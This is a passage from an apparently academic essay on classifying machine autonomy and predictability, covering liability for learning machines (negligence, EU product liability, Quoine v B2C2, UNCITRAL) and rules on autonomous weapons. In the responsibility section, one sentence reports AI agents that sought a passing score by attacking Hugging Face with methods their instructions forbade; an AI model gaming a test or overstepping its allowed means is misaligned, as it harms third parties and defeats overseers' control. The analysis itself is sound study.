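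| Control of the program (Mitchell and colleagues) | Not covered | Tool call | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Fully autonomous | Tool call |
| INSYTE (Porter and colleagues) | 0, 5, 5 | 1, 5, 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 4, 2 | 5, 2, 3 | 3, 5, 3 |
| Mandate (Ferreira) | Delegated system | Delegated agent | Delegated agent | Delegated agent | Delegated agent | Autonomous agent |
| Bostrom's types | Tool | Genie | Genie | Genie | Genie | None fits well |

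Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, a Waymo car and a language model with tools, and Ferreira classified the thermostat, the coding agent and the self-play learner, all under their own schemes. The other entries are based on the published definitions, and several are debatable. For instance, the driverless taxi's user is an approver if "user" means the remote staff who help when the taxi is stuck, but closer to an observer if it means the passenger. Mitchell and colleagues designed their scale for programs built around learned models, especially language models, so it fits the cars and game players only loosely.

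The thermostat is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, although both are about human involvement. After setting the temperature, the householder has nothing to do, which makes her an observer, the user's role at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how many tasks a system can handle as well as how much supervision it needs, and the thermostat can handle only one task.

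The predictability row is the least informative for comparing these systems, since five of them have the same entry. It doesn't distinguish a chess engine, which can at worst lose a game, from a taxi that could hit someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure this difference separately as efficacy, meaning how much a system can affect and how serious the effects are. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 and the Waymo car 4. The entry for the coding agent also rests on the assumption that the agent pursues the goal its developer stated.

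### An autonomous machine with a known goal

Ferreira calls the self-play learner autonomous, although its goal is fixed and anyone can find it in the code. It is rewarded for winning, so its developers can predict that it will try to win and will probably get better at it, but they can't predict its moves. In these respects it is like the chess engine, which belongs to the "delegated" category because someone has asked it to play.

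Covrigaru and Lindsay would disagree, because the learner has only one top-level goal. Much of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. They mean that a machine selects among its goals, while Ferreira means that nobody has authority over how it pursues them.

But the classification is also doubtful on Ferreira's own terms. He writes that an owner who records goals for an agent, and keeps the authority to revoke or override them, is a principal. A laboratory that trains a self-play learner can usually stop the training, change the reward and start again. If setting a thermostat creates a mandate, writing a reward would seem to create one too. He could reply that the learner is not acting on anyone's behalf, and that the laboratory's power to stop it comes from ownership. That reply would be more convincing for a program released beyond anyone's control than for an ordinary research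 project.

### A supervised machine can still surprise its supervisor

Suppose a company installs the same driving software in a test car with a safety driver and in a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The test car is at A.2 and the taxi at A.4, but nobody can predict when either will brake. The safety driver can take over when the software does something unexpected, but her presence doesn't change how often that happens.

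Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents at A.1 may need only simple measures, such as periodic review, because their actions are predictable and tightly constrained. But the definition of A.1 doesn't guarantee predictability. A neural network whose only task is to flag suspicious payments could be at A.1. Its actions are tightly constrained, since it can only flag a payment or let it pass, but the bank may be unable to predict which payments it will flag tomorrow.

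People leave a thermostat alone because they know what it will do. Supervision is often a response to unpredictability, but it can have other causes. One machine may have a full-time supervisor because the law requires it, and another because nobody knows what it will do next. A scale based on oversight gives both the same level, whereas classifying them by predictability shows that only the second is likely to surprise its supervisor.

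Predictability also affects how well supervision works. A safety driver who knows that the car often fails to recognise stopped lorries can be ready to brake when she sees one. Otherwise, she has to notice the mistake, understand it and brake, perhaps within two seconds. The pilots of the Asiana flight were in a similar position with their autothrottle. Porter and colleagues make the related point that INSYTE can reveal when a system relies on close human monitoring but has other characteristics that make it hard to monitor.

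The schemes are therefore useful to different people. A taxi company staffing a control room can use the scales of human involvement to judge how often its cars will need human help. A programmer deciding what a language model may do can use Mitchell and colleagues' levels, and a hospital comparing two robots for the same ward can use INSYTE. Ferreira's criterion identifies who can stop an agent. Predictability matters most to someone who must decide, before a machine starts, whether to accept what it might do.

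### Categories or a continuous measure

Predictability is a matter of degree, and so are most of the characteristics in these schemes. Porter and colleagues write that each of their eight scales is probably best seen as continuous, and that they divided each into levels for ease of use. Some of the sixteen people who tested INSYTE found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels, particularly 2 and 3.

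A small difference at a boundary can change a system's category. Ferreira scores each system by how fully it has the general features of agency. A simple chatbot scores 33 per cent, and a chat assistant with memory and tools scores 39 per cent. The scores differ only because the assistant partly weighs what matters in its situation. This is enough to make the assistant an agent, while the chatbot is only a delegated system.

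A continuous measure would avoid such jumps. Suppose that three vans take their usual route on 90, 88 and 60 per cent of days, and the firm knows these figures but can't tell in advance which days will be different. If *p* is the proportion of days on the usual route, the average penalty for the best forecast on the Brier score is

$$p(1-p)$$

| Days on the usual route | Average penalty | Category, if the limit is 0.10 |
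|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | Predictable |
| 88% | 0.11 | Unpredictable |
| 60% | 0.24 | Unpredictable |

The categories separate two vans that are almost the same and group together two that are very different. The penalties reflect both the similarity and the difference. But a single penalty covering goals and means would repeat the mistake that Porter and colleagues find in the old scales, because a van with a known address and an unknown route could get the same score as a cart with a known track and an unknown stop. A continuous measure needs at least one number for the goal and another for the means.

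Defenders of categories can reply that rules need thresholds. An official has to grant or refuse a licence, and a firm needs to know which before it sends out a van. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test AI agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or surroundings. An agent certified at level 3 would have to consult its user during the work. Both developer and user can follow that instruction, whereas a certificate giving only a score, such as 0.11, would help them much less.

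Regulators have good reason to put thresholds in rules, but they can still measure predictability on a continuous scale. Speed is continuous, and the law sets a lower limit outside a school than on a motorway. Similarly, a regulator could demand more predictable braking from a van in a pedestrian area than on a private road. If the measure were only "predictable" or "unpredictable", the regulator couldn't set different limits for different places.

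Wherever the threshold lies, some developers will aim to finish just on the right side of it. Porter and colleagues suggest that someone who can't decide between two levels could choose the higher one, to avoid underestimating the risk. With a continuous measure, the regulator could instead leave a margin for error, and a wider one if the developer had tested the van only in good weather. Even then, machines on opposite sides of a line may be equally dangerous. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user to click "approve" first. The two are at different levels, but if users nearly always approve, the risks are much the same.

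## Who answers for means that nobody foresaw

A courier firm that sends out a self-driving van accepts some risk of an accident, though it can't predict what the van will be doing when one happens. Suppose the van turns into a side street to avoid a queue, passes too close to a market stall and breaks a shopper's leg. The firm asked only for a delivery, and no developer wrote a rule telling the van to turn there. People may ask who is to blame, and a court may have to decide who pays. The answers can differ, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault.

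### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts with ordinary devices, whose manuals set out what they will do in normal use. Someone who follows the manual has control of the device and so takes on responsibility for it. Everyone knows how a candle works without a manual, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

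One of Matthias's learning machines is a lift in an office tower, which works out by trial and error where passengers will be waiting. Suppose that it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't program the lift to do this, because the lift has been changing its own settings ever since it started work. Matthias's argument is:

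1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, nobody can foresee or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

He doesn't expect people to solve the problem by giving up these machines, because simpler programs can't explore planets or control traffic.

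The first premise is true in some form, but much depends on what people must know and control to be responsible. Someone who drops bottles from a balcony is responsible for injuring a passer-by even if she couldn't have predicted which one, because she knew that people walked below and could have kept hold of the bottles. The courier firm likewise decides whether to send out a van and which districts it may enter. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait, but the warning would have been about long waits like that one.

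The second premise is true of particular actions but much less true of general patterns. Matthias stresses that errors are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error, so the manufacturer can foresee that its lifts will make some. He replies in a footnote that a statistical fact doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. But statistics can give people knowledge and control. Suppose a company runs 1,000 lifts, each lift answers 1,000 calls a day, and one call in a million goes unanswered for half an hour. The company should expect this to happen about once a day. It can't tell where, but it could add a rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. If it knows the figure and does nothing, it is responsible for the waits.

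Sometimes no such precaution exists. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to avoid missing cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. If it wrongly tells a healthy patient that she has cancer, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as perhaps nobody is to blame when a careful doctor makes a mistake. Matthias gives a similar example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own, and he says that society bears the loss in such accidents. Blameless accidents are not new, but learning machines may make them more common, which is a reason to arrange compensation.

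Many current machines also differ from Matthias's lift. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before they release it, so they can test the same model that customers will use. They may miss a dangerous behavior, but they can't say that the model learned it after the sale.

### Whose choice was it?

Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, rejects the responsibility gap because he thinks only strong autonomy can move responsibility from one agent to another. If Smith hires Jones to service his car and Jones doesn't do it, Jones is responsible when a fault goes unnoticed. If Jackson orders a dog to destroy a neighbour's furniture, Jackson is responsible, although the dog decides how to tear it up. Köhler thinks machines are like the dog because they choose the means to goals that people set, so people remain responsible even when they don't control the means.

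The example makes responsibility look easier to assign than it is, because Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed. If he instead sent the dog to fetch a newspaper and it knocked over a cyclist on the way, the dog would still not be responsible, but Jackson's responsibility would depend on things like whether the dog had run into the road before. Köhler gives a good reason not to hold a weakly autonomous machine responsible, but he doesn't show how much responsibility the operator has.

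His argument also assumes that the machine pursues the goal that people gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought a passing score by methods that OpenAI's instructions had ruled out. Popa's account in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* handles such cases better because it considers the goals behind a system's design as well as its immediate task. She argues that the goals behind the design always come from people, and that any goals a system sets for itself are subgoals of human goals. Her example is an app that monitors mental health and, when in doubt, overestimates the user's risk of self-harm. This choice makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help. If the app fails, Popa traces responsibility to the designers and programmers, and possibly to medical staff who thought the app suitable for the patient.

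The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby suggest in an article for The Conversation that a machine's unexpected choice can count as its own. They imagine a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on a crossing, and they apply Thomas Aquinas's idea that the intellect supplies possible actions and the will chooses among them. If the developers wrote explicit rules for crossings, they are responsible, because the action comes from the "intellect" they gave the taxi. If the crossing had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something its developers didn't intend, the taxi is responsible, because the action comes mainly from its "will".

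This would give developers a reason to write fewer rules. A company might avoid responsibility for accidents at crossings by letting its taxis learn how to behave there instead of telling them exactly what to do. It is also unclear what it would mean to hold a taxi responsible, since it has no money to pay the pedestrian and no fear of punishment. According to an ancient story, the people of Thasos put a statue on trial after it fell on a man who had been flogging it, found it guilty and threw it into the sea. Punishing the statue can't have made similar accidents with other statues less likely. Köhler's view is more useful because it keeps attention on people who could have acted differently.

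### The kind of harm and the way it happens

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. In English and Scottish law, it is usually enough that a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm, so someone can be liable even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how their machine would cause it.

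The standard example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore with one of the lamps. The lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The workers could not reasonably have foreseen an explosion, but they could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The judges considered burns from the explosion to be the same kind of harm, so the boy won.

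The shopper with the broken leg therefore doesn't have to prove that the courier firm could have foreseen the queue, the side street or the stall, because everyone knows that vans can injure people by hitting them. The van's freedom to choose its means gives the firm no defence on this point.

She does have to prove that the firm was careless, as the Post Office workers were when they left the manhole unattended. If the firm bought a well-tested van, installed every update and kept it away from streets it handled badly, she may lose her claim even though the harm was foreseeable. Even if the firm was careless, she may struggle to prove it, because the evidence could be in software that she cannot examine. In a negligence claim, a victim is more likely to go without compensation because she cannot prove fault than because the harm happened in a surprising way.

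The outcome can also depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Soon after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A cover had slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The worker lost because the judges held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, although either could have burned him. As with a machine's goal, almost anything can be made to seem foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing it more broadly or more narrowly. This leaves more room for argument about a coding agent than about a van, because a van can hurt people in only a few familiar ways, while an agent with network access might delete files, leak addresses or place unwanted orders.

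### Product, employee, animal or agent

The law already makes people answer for things that they don't fully control. Lawyers can compare an autonomous machine to a product, an employee, an animal or an agent, each of which has its own rules. In simplified form, the usual rules in English law are:

| If the machine is like | Who pays | What the other side has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or seller | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
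| An employee | The employer | The employee did something legally wrong in the course of the job |
| An animal | The keeper | It belonged to a dangerous species, or the keeper knew what made this one dangerous |
| An agent | The principal | The agent acted within the authority it had or appeared to have |

The employee model comes closest to the distinction between means and goals. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and caused an accident. His employer had forbidden this, but had to pay because he was trying to win passengers for the company. In a later case, an auditor with a grudge against the supermarket chain Morrisons, his employer, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons did not have to pay, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not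 his employer's business. Employers often have to pay for means they never wanted, but are less likely to have to when an employee pursues a goal of his own.

This model is hard to apply to a van, because it normally requires the employee to have done something legally wrong, and a van can't be negligent. A court could ask whether a human driver who did the same thing would have been negligent. That test might work for a van that passes too close to a stall, but not for a program that does a job no human could do.

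In the animal model, liability can depend on what the keeper knew. The keeper of a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, even if she was careful and its behaviour was surprising. The keeper of a dog usually has to pay without proof of carelessness only if she knew about the trait that made it dangerous. The rule for dogs would suit a van with a learned habit of cutting corners, since its owner would become liable once she had read about the habit in a test report. But someone would first have to decide which rule applies to which machines.

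The agent model mainly concerns contracts. If a buyer authorises an agent to buy a painting and the agent agrees to a high price, the buyer generally has to pay it. A program that trades on its owner's behalf does a similar job, although it isn't a legal person.

### Absurd prices: *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide what happens when two programs trade at a price that no human trader would have accepted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Mr Boonen, had designed. The program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. In case there were none, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

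In April 2017, Quoine neglected to make some changes to its systems, and the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders stopped producing them. B2C2's program switched to its fallback price. The same failure caused Quoine's software to close the positions of two other customers, which meant buying ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, it bought ether from B2C2 for about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

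A court can undo a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until after the programs had made them. The majority of the judges decided that, for a deterministic program, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time he writes the program until it makes the contract. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

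The majority concluded that Boonen did not expect these trades, since he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm of events". He had chosen the price partly to keep his program running and partly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about the terms. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract and lost a separate claim for breach of trust.

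One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought it unfair for B2C2 to keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as an error.

The majority's rule is reasonable for a program like Boonen's, because he chose the fallback price and could explain why. If a trading program had instead learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever the exchange was nearly empty, its programmer might never have considered that price, and a court that looked only at his knowledge would probably let the contract stand. A firm could then profit more safely from other people's mistakes by using a program it understood less well. Mance's test avoids this result because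 it doesn't depend on how the program arrived at its price.

The Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court, so its decision settled the dispute. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned only deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that might have "a mind of its own".

### What the user could have expected

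UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law treats what an automated system does as the action of the person who uses it, even if the result is unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own, which rules out Danks and Kirby's suggestion.

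An optional article protects the user from some surprises. The other party to the contract can't rely on what the system did if both of these conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose a restaurant's ordering program normally buys 20 kilograms of potatoes and one day orders 20 tonnes. If the restaurant had no reason to expect this, and the supplier knows how much the restaurant usually orders, the supplier can't insist on the sale. A supplier that has never dealt with the restaurant, and often sells by the tonne, can probably insist on it.

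This article specifies most of what a claim about predictability needs. The person predicting is the user, and a court may consider what information she had about the system's design. The relevant time is when the system acts. The prediction concerns the system's output, such as the order for potatoes, not the steps that led to it. UNCITRAL mainly had AI programs in mind, but the article also covers deterministic ones.

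The article might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. The customers could argue that they had no reason to expect such prices. B2C2 could reply that none of its staff knew of the trades at the time, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable trader in that position should have known. The parties' own agreement also overrides the article, and Quoine's terms stated that completed trades were irreversible.

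A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it, and the country can leave out the article on unexpected actions when it does. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* notes that legislation will probably take time. The institute is therefore working with UNCITRAL on standard terms that businesses could put into their contracts sooner.

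### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that the directive treats software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, as a product.

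A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts will consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. One of the directive's recitals, which help courts interpret it, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a learning machine therefore can't escape liability simply by saying that the machine learned the behaviour by itself. It also can't argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control or a missing safety update. If it refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. This would help the shopper, who can't examine the van's software herself.

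Predictability still matters to one defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence. It depends on what the best-informed expert could have found out, so a company gains nothing by neglecting to test its product. The company might still argue that nobody could have discovered a dangerous learned behaviour before it occurred. Courts will have to decide how that argument fits with the recital.

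The directive also allows only people to claim, not companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it covers harm to persons but not money that an AI agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear their own agents' losses. The shopper could claim for her leg, but someone whose agent paid 250 times the market price for ether would need another remedy.

The new rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. Member states must change their laws by the same date. Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating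 software as a product, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and the law has not changed.

The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for AI liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided about bringing them back. *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* (Mondaq) describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts presume an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise.

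### When the category changes who pays

Whether the classification matters depends on which rule a court applies:

| Rule | If nobody could predict the means | If the machine chose its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Seldom matters if the kind of harm was foreseeable | May matter, because the harm may be of a different kind |
| Employer's liability, if courts extended it to machines | Seldom matters | Could free the operator |
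| EU product liability | Matters only to the defence about scientific knowledge | May be evidence of a defect |
| Contract, under *Quoine* | Matters if the programmer did not foresee the mistake | Not decided |
| Contract, under UNCITRAL's optional article | Matters if the result was unexpected too | Matters if the result was unexpected |

If the shopper sues the manufacturer under the EU directive, it makes little difference whether the van followed fixed rules or chose its own route. If the van had instead abandoned its delivery to pursue a goal of its own, the firm might escape liability on the employee model, as Morrisons did. On the product model, the manufacturer would be in a worse position, because nobody expects a delivery van to choose its own goals. The product model seems better here. A dishonest employee can at least go to prison or pay damages, but if everyone else were excused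 because the van acted independently, the shopper would have nobody to claim from.

Under strict liability, predictability still affects the cost of insurance. Suppose that 10,000 vans injure ten people a year, at an average cost of €50,000 each. The insurer must collect €500,000 a year, or €50 per van, plus enough to cover its own costs. To set this price, it needs the statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed, but it doesn't need to know which van will hit whom. However, the vans all run the same software, so their accidents are not independent. One faulty update could cause similar accidents in several cities on the same morning, and the insurer could not predict this from last year's figures.

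## Weapons rules that turn on predictability

To comply with the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, a commander needs some forecast of a weapon's effects before she uses it. She must direct each attack at a military objective, such as a tank or an ammunition depot, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. She must not attack if she expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

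The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the treaty requires. A rocket so inaccurate that it can only be relied on to hit a city is a weapon of the first kind. A contagious disease is of the second kind because, even if it reaches the soldiers it was meant for, it then spreads beyond them.

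A forecast can satisfy these rules without being exact. An artillery officer can't say where each shell will land, but she may know from tests that half of them fall within 50 metres of her aim point. That may be accurate enough for attacking a depot in an empty field but not one beside a school.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended on 12 May 2021 that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate the rest, as its *Autonomous weapons* explains. The prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, which the ICRC defines as those designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It would also cover autonomous weapons that target people. For the others, the ICRC recommends human supervision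 and limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use.

The definition concerns a weapon's effects. A weapon circling over a valley may make hundreds of small course changes that nobody could predict, but these matter only if they change what it hits or who else gets hurt.

Uncertainty about the exact target isn't enough to make a weapon unpredictable in this sense either. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its surroundings match a general description of a target, so its user can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. This is true of every autonomous weapon. If it were enough to make a weapon unpredictable, there would be no other autonomous weapons for the ICRC to regulate. However, the ICRC (2019) used the word more broadly in a paper for the United Nations talks,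 calling the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable because the user is unsure of the specific target and the timing.

Because the definition covers use as well as design, the same weapon could be lawful in a desert and unlawful in a town. But the word "sufficiently" leaves open how good the forecast has to be.

The word "explained" adds a further demand. Suppose a weapon recognises tanks with a neural network and has been right in 990 tests out of 1,000. An officer could predict its results quite well without being able to explain how it identifies tanks. But if the tests all took place in summer, the network might have learned to identify tanks by their dusty tracks, and the record would be a poor guide to its performance in snow. An explanation would help her judge when she can rely on the record. Requiring one would also rule out some weapons that work well for reasons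 nobody understands.

### Who selects the target

The United States classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

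The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new version drops the word "human". The change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out.

The American test and the Red Cross test can give different answers about the same weapon:

| | Effects predictable enough | Effects not predictable enough |
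|---|---|---|
| An operator selects the target | A guided missile fired at a tank in open country | A guided missile fired at a tank of toxic gas in a town |
| The weapon selects the target | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles far out at sea | A drone that hunts for army lorries in a crowded city |

A missile fired at a gas tank may hit exactly where its operator intended, but she can't predict where the wind will carry the gas. A ship's gun may select its own targets, but its crew know that it will fire only at something small and fast that is heading for them.

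The directive treats predictability as something to test for. Testers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban them as a class. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

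### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument.

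GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, combined the two approaches. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon much as the Americans do, as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It then prohibited using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This is close to the Red Cross ban, but it doesn't demand an explanation. The draft also required the forecast to come from the people responsible for using the weapon, so an engineer's understanding would not be enough if the officer didn't share it.

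One clause of the draft concerned the weapon's goal. States were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters, whether by learning during use or otherwise, without human intervention. A weapon that met this condition could have weak but not strong autonomy.

A draft of July 2026 went further, requiring the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep this requirement, which it saw as part of putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. But on 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms in the draft's paragraph containing this requirement as agreed terms of humanitarian law. His remarks appear in an automatic transcript,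 the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus the following night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final version no longer included references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

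A forecast is still needed after the word "predictability" is removed, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch later told delegates that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Explainability is probably the greater loss for those who wanted it, since existing law doesn't require as clearly that anyone be able to explain how a weapon recognises its targets.

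The group also had to decide how specific a human's choice of target must be, and In den Bosch stated its understanding on 4 September. People planning an attack have determined a "specific group of targets" if they have picked out a particular enemy formation, but if they have named only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. He added that this is only a working definition, and that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

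News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The month before, 163 states had supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate one. But the convention works by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

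As these outlets describe it, the decision concerned how the work would continue and did not settle the definition of an autonomous weapon or an unpredictable one. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The ICRC responded by repeating its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

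### A loitering munition with three limits

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that, like the Harpy, searches an area for a target and then dives into it. Suppose that an officer wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars and sets three limits for such a munition:

- It may attack only radars whose signals match a stored pattern.
- It must stay within a square ten kilometres across.
- It must crash harmlessly after 40 minutes if it has found nothing.

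The stored pattern is what Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from a British arms-control group, calls a target profile: the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. With these settings, the officer knows some things before the launch and not others:

| She can predict | She cannot predict |
|---|---|
| It will strike once at most | Whether it will strike at all |
| Any strike will be inside the square and within 40 minutes | The place and the minute |
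| It will dive at something that matches the profile | Which radar that will be, or whether the match is correct |
| How far the blast will reach | Who will be within reach of it |

The left-hand column assumes that the equipment works. An enemy who jams the munition's navigation might send it outside the square.

Whether her forecast is good enough depends largely on what is in the square. Suppose, for illustration, that the munition recognises 95 per cent of the enemy radars it encounters and wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilian ones. If the square is a stretch of desert with four enemy radars and one weather radar, she should expect 3.8 correct matches (4 × 0.95) and 0.02 false ones (1 × 0.02), so about one match in 190 would be false. If the square is a port with one enemy radar and 30 merchant ships, each with a navigation radar, she should expect 0.95 correct matches and 0.6 false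 ones, so nearly two matches in five would be false. The munition is the same in both places and she knows equally little about its flight path, but over the port she can hardly claim to be directing it at a military objective.

Even a correct match can have a result she wouldn't accept. Suppose one of the four desert radars stands next to a clinic. If the munition is equally likely to find any of the four first, there is a one-in-four chance it will dive at that one. She can remove this risk by moving the edge of the square to exclude the clinic and the radar beside it. The munition will still select its own path and target, but only from the other three radars.

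The time limit matters because her information gets out of date. Many air-defence radars are mounted on lorries. If a crew needs 15 minutes to pack up and drive to another clinic inside the square, a 10-minute limit gives her much more certainty than a 40-minute one.

The type of target also affects how predictable a weapon's effects are. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. In its example, an army borrows a civilian bus to carry troops and then returns it to ordinary service. A munition searching for the bus might find it full of civilians, whereas a military radar does not switch between military and civilian use.

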